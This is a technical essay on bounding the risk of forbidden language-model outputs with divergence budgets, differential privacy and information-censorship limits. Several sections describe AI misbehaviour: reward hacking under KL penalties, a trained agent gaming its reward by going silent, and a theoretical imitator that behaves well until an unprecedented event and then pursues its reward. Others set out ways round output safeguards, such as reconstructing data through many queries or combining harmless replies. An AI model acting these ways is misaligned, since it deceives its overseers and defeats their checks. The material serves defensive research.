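Once users start to notice the weaker model, a deployer will want to refill the budget, perhaps every day or with every new session. In differential privacy, an attacker can still combine old answers with those given after a refill, so a budget of ε per day is a budget of 30ε per month.

For containment, the budgets of separate sessions don't always have to be added, because a harmless conversation may not affect the next one. If every forbidden event happens within one session, and the reference's risk in each session stays low whatever happened in earlier ones, the deployer can add the sessions' risks instead of their budgets, as with single steps. For ten sessions of 3 nats each and a reference risk of 10^-9 per session, the total risk is at most about 2 × 10^-7, whereas a combined budget of 30 nats would give no useful bound.

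Resetting the budget is therefore justified if the reference is as safe at the start of the new session as it was at the start of the first. Clearing the context helps, but many agents keep notes between sessions, and Lahjouji and Colaco warn that what an agent stores in one session can surface in another. If those notes contained a half-finished dangerous recipe, the new session would start from it with a full budget. The user can cause the same problem by pasting in the old conversation, even if the deployer has deleted it. A reference that sees neither the prompt nor the notes, like the guide model in VALID, would have the same risk in every session.

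## Whether the numbers are small enough to mean anything

A budget of 20 nats can be a strict guarantee or no guarantee at all, depending on how rarely the reference produces what the deployer fears. With δ = 0, the event bound is p(F) ≤ e^ε · η, and its right-hand side is below 1 only if

ε < ln(1/η).

At or above this threshold, a model that always gives a forbidden reply can satisfy the ratio bound. A deployer who wants to keep the risk below a target τ needs a smaller ε, at most ln(τ/η). The table gives both limits, with τ set to one in 10,000.

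| Reference risk η | Total at which the bound reaches 1 | The same per token, over 200 tokens | Largest total that meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-6 | 13.8 nats | 0.07 | 4.6 nats |
| 10^-9 | 20.7 nats | 0.10 | 11.5 nats |
| 10^-12 | 27.6 nats | 0.14 | 18.4 nats |
| e^-600 | 600 nats | 3.0 | 591 nats |

Making the reference a thousand times safer adds only 6.9 nats to each total. The last row describes a different kind of target, and no amount of ordinary safety work would get there from the first three rows.

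### Verbatim and broad targets

Suppose a reference model was not trained on a novel and gives each of its tokens a probability of about 1 in 20, which is about 3 nats. It then produces a given 200-token passage from the novel with probability around e^-600. If the deployed model has a max-divergence budget of 100 nats for the reply, it reproduces the passage with probability at most e^-500, or about 10^-217.

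Light editing of the passage hardly changes this. A copy with up to 20 substituted tokens still matches the original in at least 180 places, and there are about e^63 ways to choose the 20 positions where it may differ. If each matching token still contributes 3 nats of surprisal after a substitution, 180 matches contribute 540 nats, and all these near-copies together have a probability of at most about e^-477 under the reference.

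Let F be every reply that would help someone make a poison, and suppose that η = 10^-6. The bound on the probability of F is below 1 only if the budget for the whole reply is less than 13.8 nats, or 0.07 per token over 200 tokens. *Anchored Decoding* tested no budget smaller than 0.1 nats per token, or 20 nats in total. Even if this were a max-divergence budget, the bound would be 485, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

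The gap between the bounds for an exact passage and for the broad class widens as replies get longer. With an allowance of k nats per token, the bound for an exact passage of T tokens is e^((k−3)T), which shrinks with length if k is below 3. The bound for the broad class is e^(kT) · 10^-6, which grows with length.

Copyrighted texts tend to be targets of the first kind, long enough to be very improbable under a model that has never seen them. Vyas and colleagues note that the US Copyright Office does not protect names, titles, slogans and other short phrases, because they contain too little authorship. By contrast, the detail missing from someone's synthesis may be only ten tokens long, giving one reagent and one temperature. At 3 nats per token, a string of that length has a probability of e^-30, so a budget of 100 nats would let the model produce it every time. A tiny cap on each string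 is not enough, because the same detail does the same harm in other words and η has to include every wording.

Some targets outside copyright do resemble a memorised passage. A random access key of 40 letters and digits has a probability of about e^-165 under a reference that has never seen it, and a 100-nat budget raises that to at most e^-65. An attacker could ask for the key backwards or in code, but allowing for a million such encodings would raise η by only 13.8 nats. The method therefore suits leaked passwords and keys much better than dangerous knowledge.

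### The failure allowance at scale

In privacy, δ has to be well below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset. A procedure that publishes each person's full record with probability δ satisfies differential privacy even with ε = 0, but it exposes nδ people on average.

For containment, δ has to be judged against the number of replies. A service that gives a billion replies a day with δ = 10^-6 could produce up to 1,000 forbidden replies every day without breaking its guarantee, however small ε and η are. To limit the expected number to one a year, δ would have to be below 3 × 10^-12. Emde and colleagues make a similar calculation for a smaller service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic reply a year. That is about 315 million requests a year, so they recommend a cap of around 10^-9. But their cap applies to each string separately, and containment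 needs a cap on the whole forbidden set.

These figures assume that failures are spread over ordinary traffic. If a single prompt has the full δ of 10^-6 as its probability of failure, an attacker who sends that prompt ten times a second can expect a forbidden reply after about 28 hours.

Whether a very small δ is practical depends on where it comes from. In the advanced composition theorem, which requires a two-sided limit on the ratio, the deployer chooses δ′, and it affects the total only through the square root of ln(1/δ′). For 100 steps at ε = 0.1, lowering δ′ a millionfold, from 10^-6 to 10^-12, raises the total only modestly, from 6.3 to 8.5 nats. But if δ is something engineers have to measure, such as how often a model exceeds its ratio bound, no realistic number of samples can show that it is as low as 10^-12.

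### Average-case limits

Methods that limit KL divergence can have smaller bounds. In Vyas and colleagues' language experiment, the KL version of CP-Δ had an average bound of 0.058 per token, compared with 0.228 for the max-divergence version. But a KL bound guarantees much less than a max-divergence bound of the same number of nats.

Suppose the KL divergence of p from the reference is at most K, and write P for p(F). The bound on P follows in three steps:

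1. Sorting all replies into just two groups, forbidden and not forbidden, cannot increase the KL divergence. Therefore P · ln(P/η) + (1 − P) · ln((1 − P)/(1 − η)) ≤ K.
2. The term −(1 − P) · ln(1 − η) is never negative, so the inequality still holds without it. What remains is P · ln(1/η) − H(P) ≤ K, where H(P) = −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P).
3. H(P) is the entropy of a yes/no event, which is at most ln 2. Therefore

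p(F) ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/η).

In the copying example, with K = 100 and η = e^-600, this gives 100.7/600, or about 17%, compared with e^-500 for the max-divergence bound. The 17% bound is nearly tight, because a model that recites the passage one time in six and otherwise follows the reference has a KL divergence of just under 100 nats.

The KL bound divides K by ln(1/η), whereas the max-divergence bound multiplies η by e^K. A KL budget therefore has to be tiny to guarantee a tiny risk. With η = 10^-6, a deployer who wants a risk of at most 10^-5 can allow a max divergence of 2.3 nats but a KL divergence of only about 0.000014.

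Limiting a Rényi divergence of intermediate order bounds p(F) much more tightly than limiting KL to the same number of nats. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises from KL towards max divergence, so a limit of the same number of nats is stricter at a higher order. The table compares the bounds on p(F), using the Rényi event bound from the discussion of composition.

| Divergence limited | Copying: 100 nats, η = e^-600 | Harmful answers: 1 nat, η = 10^-6 |
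|---|---|---|
| KL | 17% | 12% |
| Rényi, order 2 | e^-250 | 0.16% |
| Max | e^-500 | 0.0003% |

The model that recites one time in six has an order-2 divergence of about 596 nats, so a 100-nat limit at that order would exclude it.

### When the log-ratio stays near its average

Vyas and colleagues prove a lemma that recovers most of the lost protection when the log-ratio varies little from reply to reply. Draw replies from p and record ln(p(y|x)/r(y|x)) for each one. The average is the KL divergence, which is at most K. Suppose the log-ratio differs from its average by more than a fraction a of that average with probability at most δ. Then

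p(F) ≤ e^((1+a)K) · η + δ.

This follows from splitting F into two parts. Replies with a log-ratio of at most (1 + a)K have a total probability of at most e^((1+a)K) · η, and the remaining replies have a total probability of at most δ. With K = 100, a = 0.2 and δ = 10^-6, the bound in the copying example falls from 17% to about one in a million.

The model that recites one time in six does not meet the condition. Its log-ratio is about 598 when it recites and slightly below zero when it doesn't, so it is never near 100. Memorisation tends to produce this kind of split. *Anchored Decoding* found that the per-token divergence between the capable model and the reference had a heavier extreme tail on copyrighted novels than on new story prompts or biographies, so the condition is most likely to fail on the prompts that matter most. A deployer also has to estimate δ from samples, which is good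 enough for copyright but not for a service with a billion replies a day.

### KL penalties in training

The same weakness affects how developers train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's judgements, then train the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. The penalty is meant to keep the language model producing outputs that the reward model scores accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size.

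For example, suppose a reply from the original model scores above t with probability t^-3. A score above 1,000 is then a one-in-a-billion event. A model that produces such replies 1% of the time raises its average score by more than 10 points, with a KL divergence from the original of only 0.15 nats. If it instead produces replies that score above a million, once in every 100,000 replies, the average rises by as much and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, the average score can rise without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero. If the high scores are errors, the replies may be no better than before.

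They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true quality, relaxing the penalty makes the replies better without limit. They tested two open reward models, one of them on 16,000 replies from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings found one with a log-probability of about −1,340. Using it in 1% of replies would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02, so training would do little to encourage it. For containment, the divergence matters more than the reward. A KL limit of 13.35 nats allows a model to produce a string of probability e^-1340 once in every hundred replies, while a max-divergence limit would have to be about 1,335 nats to allow this.

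Training with a KL penalty does not search for the worst model within a budget, and its exact optimum has a ratio bound. The optimum of reward minus penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to r(y|x) · e^(βf(y)), where f is the reward and 1/β is the weight of the penalty. If the rewards span a range R, no reply can be more than e^(βR) times as likely as under the original model, so the ratio bound is βR. Kwa and colleagues likewise note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophe. But with rewards between 0 and 1 and a penalty weight of 0.05, βR is 20 nats, which is already over the threshold for η = 10^-6. Real training also only approximates the optimum.

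Later work has tried both strengthening the penalty and removing it. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with a Rényi divergence of higher order and prove that the reward gain then stays finite for a broad family of heavy tails. In their experiments, which included attacks on the reward model, the Rényi penalty inflated extreme scores less than KL did and kept the learned reward closer to the true one. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) changes the reward model so that it no longer overrates unfamiliar replies, and finds that training then needs no KL penalty. This change removes an incentive to produce bad outputs but does not limit their probability.

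Staying close to the original model can also be harmful when that model is worse. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training had made reward hacking (scoring well without solving the task) less common than in the base model. A stronger KL penalty undid this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### Measuring the reference risk

Every threshold so far depends on η, which someone has to establish. If n test samples contain no forbidden reply, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that η is at most about 3/n, since (1 − 3/n)^n is about 5%.

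Together with the threshold, this means that after n clean samples, the event bound is informative only for a budget ε below ln(n/3). Three million clean samples can support a budget of less than 13.8 nats, and three billion less than 20.7. Each further nat requires 2.7 times as many samples, so a budget of 100 nats would require about 8 × 10^43.

Software can calculate the probability of a known passage without sampling, by running the passage through the reference model and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This is another reason verbatim copying suits the method. The software can repeat the calculation that gives e^-600 for each prompt, whereas the 10^-6 for harmful answers has to come from testing or from an argument about how the reference model was trained.

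The figure 3/n also holds only for the mix of prompts in the test. An average risk of 10^-6 could mean that the reference always gives a forbidden reply to one prompt in a million, and an attacker needs only that prompt. A reference that doesn't take the prompt as input avoids this problem.

Even then, someone has to judge the samples. If an automatic checker wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, a test with three million samples leaves about 3,000 replies for experts to read. One real failure among them raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of samples. If the checker misses half of all forbidden replies, the limit is 6/n even when the test finds no failures. If it misses an entire kind of harm, the test provides no evidence about that kind.

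Samples from the reference are also a poor guide to what optimisation will amplify. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who pay experts to label some outputs, use the labels to correct an automated judge, and then train a model to score highly with the judge. In the paper's simplified example, the original model has m equally likely bad outputs with total probability η. The judge overrates all of them, and correcting its error on each one requires labelling that output.

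With m = 1,000 and η = 10^-6, their theorem implies that 1.8 billion labelled samples from the original model are not enough. With 95% probability, so many bad outputs remain uncorrected that strong optimisation can make them common. About 20,000 labels are enough if the samples come from what they call the envelope distribution. This distribution starts from a model trained against the uncorrected judge and gives extra weight to its rarer outputs, so the labels go to the kinds of output that training is likely to lead to.

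In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), correcting the judge with ordinary samples left the reward hacking in place, while envelope samples reduced it. The method assumes that the judge is already close to the experts' view, and Dandapanthula and colleagues concede that developers usually cannot verify this. The method can lower p(F) by finding and fixing bad outputs, but it does not show that η is small.

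### When the reference is an imitator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that it is unsafe for a deployer who cannot measure η to infer it from the people whom the reference imitates. The inference would be that if trusted people would never do something, a model trained to predict their behaviour should hardly ever do it either.

Let h be the behaviour of the trusted people and r the imitator. Training makes the KL divergence of h from r small, so r gives a reasonable probability to whatever people do, but training does not similarly limit how often r does things that people don't. Suppose people never take a certain action and r takes it 1% of the time. The divergence of h from r is only 0.01 nats, an excellent score for an imitator. But a deployed model identical to r has zero divergence from r and infinite divergence from h. Max divergence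 does not solve this, because the max divergence of h from r is also 0.01. The deployer needs a limit on how much more likely an action is under r than under h, which imitation does not provide.

The problem is worse in unfamiliar situations. The main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the behaviour so far, and gives more weight to shorter programs. The argument runs as follows:

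1. For every program that predicts people well, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event E happens for the first time, and then pursues the agent's reward almost perfectly.
2. No data from before E can distinguish the two programs, so the imitator never rules out the longer one. If the addition takes b bits, programs of this kind keep at least a 2^-b share of the imitator's belief.
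3. The agent waits for E and then behaves as those programs predict. This costs it at most b bits of divergence in total, however long it continues.

With b = 20, the addition uses 13.9 nats of the divergence budget. A realistic addition would be longer, since it must describe E and the reward, and include a search for good actions. But more training data raises b only as simple events that have never happened before run out, which Cohen and colleagues prove happens extraordinarily slowly. Step 2 limits the probability ratio for every sequence of actions, so a max-divergence budget of b bits permits the same behaviour as a KL budget.

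They looked for a similar effect in a real model, the base version of Mixtral 8x7B. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. It was allowed either 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence from the base model over the whole 256-token conversation. The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came at the start. After a few silences, the base model also predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. The 10-nat agents did the same with less success. An automated judge preferred the base model's teaching to that of the 20-nat agents in 89% of comparisons.

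Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly responds to such remarks with silence, so the base model probably makes this behaviour more common than it is among people. Empty replies were at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, even though the divergence per token was lower. The researchers therefore advise developers to count a conversation's total divergence, not the average per token.

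The experiment supports only part of the theory. Mixtral is not an ideal imitator, and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to the reward. The event bound requires only that the reference have a small η, not that it resemble people. But a deployer who has tested the reference only in familiar situations has not measured η after an unprecedented event, and the theorem is a reason not to assume that η stays small there.

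As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, based on the method in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which asks for help when its models disagree. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model gives it. If the true description of the trusted people is among those models, the imitator never overestimates the probability of an action, and it gives probability zero to any action those people would never take. In that case, if an agent's KL or max divergence from the imitator is within a given budget, its divergence from the trusted people is within the same budget.

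Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. A small ensemble of models could stand in for the full set of plausible ones, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble may not contain a model close enough to the truth. The agent would also sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and staying close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people.

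## Whether harm lies in single outputs or in what many outputs reveal together

Every guarantee so far limits how often a reply or a transcript falls inside a forbidden region, F. But even if the probability of a forbidden reply were zero on every prompt, a user could still combine individually harmless replies into a harmful answer that the deployer meant to withhold.

In their survey of agents, Lahjouji and Colaco distinguish inference, where an observer can deduce something unstated from one response, from composition, where the deduction requires two or more. They consider composition the kind of disclosure that is most specific to agents and that controls on single steps address least. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies composition among several agents, each of which truthfully shares a detail that seems harmless on its own, such as a location or a role. An observer who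 combines the details can work out something sensitive, such as a person's identity.

### A slightly biased coin

Near access-freeness requires each reply to be at most 2^k times as likely as it would be under a model that had no access to a protected work. Aloni Cohen proves that a model can meet this condition for any k above zero and still let a user reconstruct its entire training data.

The safe model in the proof ignores its prompt and tosses a fair coin, replying 0 or 1. It has seen no data, so it is safe for every work. The deployed model treats the prompt as a number j and looks up the jth bit of its training data. With β = 2^k − 1, it then replies as follows:

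- If the bit is 1, it replies 1 with probability 1/2 + β/2.
- If the bit is 0, it replies 1 with probability 1/2 − β/2.

No reply is more than 1 + β = 2^k times as likely as under the fair coin, so the model is k-near access-free on every prompt. At k = 0.01 bits, β is about 0.007, and the model replies 1 with probability 50.35% or 49.65%, depending on the bit. A user learns almost nothing from one reply, but a user who sends the same prompt n times and takes the majority gets the bit wrong with probability at most e^(−nβ²/2), by a standard inequality for repeated coin tosses. About 286,000 queries bring this error probability below one in 1,000, and the user can then move on to the next bit.

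For a text of a million bits (about 125,000 characters), recovering every bit with 99% confidence would take roughly 760 billion queries, which any usage limit would prevent. Larger values of k greatly reduce the number of queries needed. At k = 20 bits, or 14 nats, the construction can return 20 bits of the data in each reply, so 50,000 queries are enough. The construction is artificial, but Cohen notes that it can be adapted to more realistic safe models.

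### Prompts that contain only ideas

Cohen's second result concerns a single prompt. It uses the lookup table described earlier, with which CP-Δ returns the full text of a work when a user enters its description. The description may consist only of ideas, which copyright does not protect. In Cohen's example, a request for rhyming advice about getting through life could return the whole of Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!*

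Cohen calls a training method "tainted" if one fixed procedure can copy a work from any training set, given only the trained model and the work's ideas. The procedure cannot contain the text of every possible work, so the text must come from the model. Cohen argues that any meaningful definition of copyright protection has to exclude tainted methods, but near access-freeness does not exclude them.

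Experiments by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi, which Cohen reviews, suggest that the weakness also appears in practice. They tested an image generator protected by a version of CP-k, using the original caption of a copyrighted picture as the prompt. Of single images, 0.40% infringed, but generating images repeatedly and keeping the closest match raised the rate to 13.64%. Their version accepted a fixed share of the images instead of using a fixed threshold, so the CP-k theorem does not apply to it directly.

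### Why private training survives many queries

Training with differential privacy avoids both failures because of a property called post-processing. If M is an (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanism, then applying any computation f to its output is also (ε, δ)-differentially private, as long as f does not use the data again. This is because f(M(D)) lands in a set S exactly when M(D) lands in the set of outputs that f maps into S, and the privacy inequality for M covers every set of outputs. If f is random, the inequality holds for each outcome of its randomness and therefore on average.

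In private training, M is the training procedure and its output is the finished model. Everything a user does afterwards, whether it takes one query or a billion, is a computation on that model, so it uses no privacy budget beyond what training used.

In the coin example, the near access-free model stores the bit exactly and adds fresh noise to it in each reply, which a user can remove by averaging many replies. If training instead had to be differentially private with ε = 1 for that bit, the model could store a noisy copy that is correct 73% of the time. A user with unlimited queries could learn the stored copy exactly, but that copy would still be wrong 27% of the time.

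### The clean-room theorem

Cohen turns this into a guarantee about copying. In reverse engineering, a clean room is a team that builds a compatible product from a description of what the original does, without ever seeing the original. The mathematical version imagines the same user working with a model whose training data left out a work c and everything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, for every such c, they would copy it in the clean room with probability at most β. (The definition also counts copying any work that the training data never included.)

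The theorem needs a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any copyrighted work. The dataset may contain the cover of *Abbey Road* or a parody of it, but not both. It may contain any number of *Mona Lisa* parodies, because the original is out of copyright. Let N be the number of copyrighted works that the data draws on. The proof has three steps:

1. Leaving out c and everything derived from it removes at most one item. The real dataset and the clean-room dataset are therefore neighbours or identical.
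2. By differential privacy and post-processing, the user copies c in reality with probability at most e^ε · β + δ.
3. Adding this up over the N works, plus β for all the works outside the data, gives a total risk of at most (e^ε · N + 1)·β + N·δ.

In an example with ε = 5 and N = 200,000, Cohen estimates that a novelist who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk of copying needs a β of about 10^-15, and that someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk needs about 10^-6. The formula requires smaller values. It multiplies β by e^5 · 200,000, or about 30 million, so the novelist needs 3 × 10^-17 and the toast writer 3 × 10^-9. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can reach 10^-6 or 10^-9. At 10^-9 the theorem limits the risk to 3%, which is low enough for the toast writer, but at 10^-6 the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

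Cohen describes the result as mostly theoretical for now. Summing over all N works is pessimistic, since a photorealistic bird will never resemble the Cat in the Hat. Obtaining golden data is the harder problem. Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and one large enough to train a general model from scratch is hopeless.

### Private training at full scale

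A whole language model can be trained with differential privacy, but it performs worse. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with a billion parameters and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^-10 for each training sequence of 1,024 tokens. When the team gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training excerpts, it did not reproduce the next 50 for any of them, even approximately. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some. But VaultGemma performs only about as well as non-private models from five years earlier. It scored 11.2% on a trivia test where Gemma 3, at the same size, scored 39.8%.

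The guarantee weakens with repetition. Some documents could enter VaultGemma's training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For a passage with seven copies, ε rises to 14, which allows the passage to change an output's probability by a factor of 1.2 million. For a fact stated in 1,000 sequences, ε would be 2,000.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. Private training therefore tends to prevent a model from learning a trade secret that appears in one document, but not hazardous chemistry that textbooks repeat.

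A privately trained model may also output a made-up answer instead of "I don't know". When Ramesh and colleagues had models write articles about AI products, an automated checker judged 37.7% of the claims correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private fine-tuning with ε = 16, and 31.6% with ε = 8.

### Secrets that a deployer could protect

Differential privacy compares the actual data with an alternative in which the secret is missing or different. The full guarantee can carry over to containment only where such an alternative exists. A customer's file, an access code or an unpublished formula in one internal report would qualify, because the deployer can describe what the system would look like without it.

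Many of these secrets are in the model's context, not its training data, and models are bad at concealing them. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and had them write a story. A second model, given the word and two stories, could identify the story written by a model that had been given that word more often than chance. Short jokes revealed nothing about the word, because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever the word was.

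Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, did the same with secret numbers and eight commercial models. None of the models revealed its number in 160 direct attempts. But a trained decoder, using replies to ordinary requests, recovered every two-digit number from two of the models and 82% of four-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6. A filter that checks each reply for the secret would have missed these leaks. More emphatic instructions to protect the number made it easier to recover from Claude Opus 4.6.

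Fairoze and colleagues conclude that a defence would have to make the replies nearly independent of the protected value, which is what differential privacy requires. They think training could achieve this for a short number, where every alternative is known. For a secret in free text, nobody can list the alternatives, and it is unclear how to train for it.

The main advantage of private training is also lost when the secret is in the context, because the model reads the secret again for every reply and the ε values add up. As with RootGuard, one solution is to use only a single private release. *InvisibleInk* (2025) generates long texts from confidential documents with differential privacy, by limiting the scores from which the model draws each token. A deployer could produce such a text once and give it to the assistant in place of the originals, so that all later replies would be post-processing.

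### No worse than the reference

Post-processing also works for a ratio bound between a deployed model and a reference. Let H be any result that a user might reach with the help of the replies, such as a correct copy of a text or a working method. The result depends only on the transcript and on things that are the same with either model, such as the user's own knowledge. If the ratio bounds for all the replies add up to at most K, then

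p(H) ≤ e^K · r(H),

where r(H) is the probability that the same user, following the same strategy, would reach H with the reference. The harm does not have to appear in any reply.

Limiting the total over all of a user's queries partly addresses the attack in Cohen's reconstruction theorem. Suppose the protected text is 1,000 random bits. A user with only a fair coin guesses it with probability 2^-1000. If the deployer limits the total to 20 bits, the user reconstructs the text with probability at most 2^-980. At 0.01 bits per query, this limit allows 2,000 queries. A limit on the total therefore prevents the reconstruction that a limit on each reply allows, provided the deployer can stop users from opening new accounts.

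The inequality protects much less against misuse of knowledge that the reference also has. A reference that answers ordinary chemistry questions may supply the same harmless pieces. If the user would succeed with the reference 30% of the time, the bound on p(H) reaches 1 at K = 1.2 nats, and even K = 0 leaves the risk at 30%. Adding up the risks of single steps does not help either, because it assumes that every forbidden transcript contains a forbidden step.

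### Information censorship

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose to limit what a person can learn about a forbidden answer, instead of which texts the model may produce. Let q be a question and A the set of answers to it that count as forbidden knowledge. A person starts with some probability for each possible answer a, prior(a), and updates it to post(a) after reading the replies. The leakage is

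Σ post(a) · ln( post(a)/prior(a) ), summed over the answers in A.

A reply that raises someone's confidence in a forbidden answer from 10% to 90% leaks 2.0 nats. A reply that raises it from 0.1% to 0.9% also multiplies it by nine, but leaks only 0.02 nats because the person still does not believe the answer. Becoming certain of a permitted answer does not count as a leak.

A system provides information censorship at level λ for k questions if the average leakage is at most λ for every set of k questions and every starting belief in a chosen set Φ. (Glukhov and colleagues write ε for this limit, but it is an average amount of information, not a ratio bound.)

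They show how to meet the definition with a mechanism modelled on randomised response:

1. Find the largest average leakage that one question can cause under any belief in Φ. Call it m.
2. With probability t = λ/m, return the model's reply. (If λ is larger than m, always return it.)
3. Otherwise, return a fixed safe string, such as an empty one.

The empty string reveals nothing, so the average leakage is t times that of the model's own reply, and therefore at most λ. Suppose the forbidden answer is a random six-digit code, which the model gives to anyone who asks. Then m = ln(10^6) = 13.8 nats, and a limit of λ = 0.1 gives t = 0.7%. A single request for the code therefore has a 0.7% chance of getting all of it, even though the average leakage is within the limit. For a real language model, nobody knows how to calculate m over all possible questions.

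### Leakage over several questions

Glukhov and colleagues also give a composition theorem. Over k questions, the total leakage is at most

kλ + the sum of the dependence terms,

where each dependence term measures how strongly a reply is tied to the earlier ones once the true answer is known. If the true answer fully determines the model's replies, these terms are zero. The k questions are fixed in advance, so the theorem does not cover a person who chooses each question after reading the last reply.

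In the code example, the bound reaches 13.8 nats after 138 requests, and by then the user has a 63% chance of having received the code. To keep the total to 0.1 nats over 1,000 requests, the deployer would have to return only one reply in 138,000.

The proof is sound if every possible answer counts as forbidden, as with the code, but the theorem can fail if only some do. Suppose an assistant must not reveal that a company is planning a merger. An outsider believes there is a 1% chance of a merger, a 49.5% chance that the company is only moving offices and a 49.5% chance that it is only replacing its finance director. A merger would involve both changes. A "yes" about one change raises the outsider's probability of a merger to only 2%, and each question leaks 0.007 nats on average. A "yes" about both makes the merger certain, and the two questions together leak 0.046 nats on average, more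 than three times the theorem's limit of 0.014. The company's plans determine both answers, so the dependence term is zero and doesn't raise the limit.

The theorem would hold if every answer counted as forbidden. But then learning whether the office is moving would count as 0.69 nats of forbidden information, and the deployer would be limiting harmless information too.

The choice of Φ causes a further problem. The composition theorem was inspired by *Pufferfish Privacy* (Nuradha and Goldfeld, 2022). Pufferfish generalises differential privacy by letting the designer choose which secrets to protect and which beliefs to protect them against. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) constructs a mechanism that satisfies the definition for a limited set of beliefs but reveals the secret after three runs on average. If the designer allows every possible belief, Pufferfish becomes differential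 privacy again, and the privacy losses add up in the usual way.

Allowing every belief requires the replies to be nearly the same whatever the secret is. This is reasonable for a password, which could have been different, but it makes little sense for a fact of chemistry, because a model whose replies didn't depend on the facts could not teach chemistry.

### The cost to usefulness

If empty replies are useless to ordinary users, randomised response multiplies the model's usefulness to them by t. In the code example, applying it to every prompt would also withhold 99.3% of answers about gardening.

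A better mechanism could be more selective, but Glukhov and colleagues prove a limit that applies to all of them. The information that a reply gives an ordinary user about their own question is at most the sum of three terms:

- the leakage limit λ
- the uncertainty about the user's answer that would remain if the forbidden answer were known
- the information that the reply gives about permitted answers to the forbidden question

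For a gardener asking about roses, the second term is large because knowing how to make a nerve agent doesn't help answer the question. The theorem then places little or no practical restriction on a useful reply. For a toxicologist whose answer follows entirely from the forbidden one, the second term is zero, and a useful reply has to exceed the limit unless it mostly concerns permitted answers. The limit therefore most restricts useful replies to users whose work is closest to the forbidden subject.

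*SNEAK* (2026) measured a similar tradeoff in practice by testing whether models could write useful messages without giving away a secret. Several models scored near the maximum for usefulness but leaked heavily. More generic messages leaked less but were less useful, and no model consistently combined high usefulness with low leakage.

### Knowledge that is available elsewhere

Forbidden knowledge is often in libraries and on the web, which makes it hard to decide what a model's replies have leaked. Glukhov and colleagues count only the change in a person's beliefs, so a reply leaks nothing to someone who already knows the answer. But the limit must hold for every belief in Φ. If Φ includes the beliefs of people who have never looked the subject up, a reply that repeats a textbook counts in full, even though they could have opened the textbook. Such a reply leaks nothing if Φ is restricted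 to the beliefs of people who have read everything public, but then the guarantee doesn't cover a beginner who would never have found or understood the textbook.

The measure can also rank replies in an odd order. If an expert is undecided between two methods, a reply that settles which one works leaks 0.69 nats, and the expert then knows how to proceed. A reply that raises a beginner's confidence in the right method from one in a million to 10% leaks more, 1.15 nats, but the beginner still doesn't know how to proceed.

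When the knowledge is public, "no worse than the reference" may be the most a deployer can reasonably offer. The probability r(H) already includes whatever the user can find without the deployed model, so a small total K means the model adds little to it. But K covers only one company's replies. In the merger example, an outsider could put each question to a different company's assistant, and each company would see only one harmless question.
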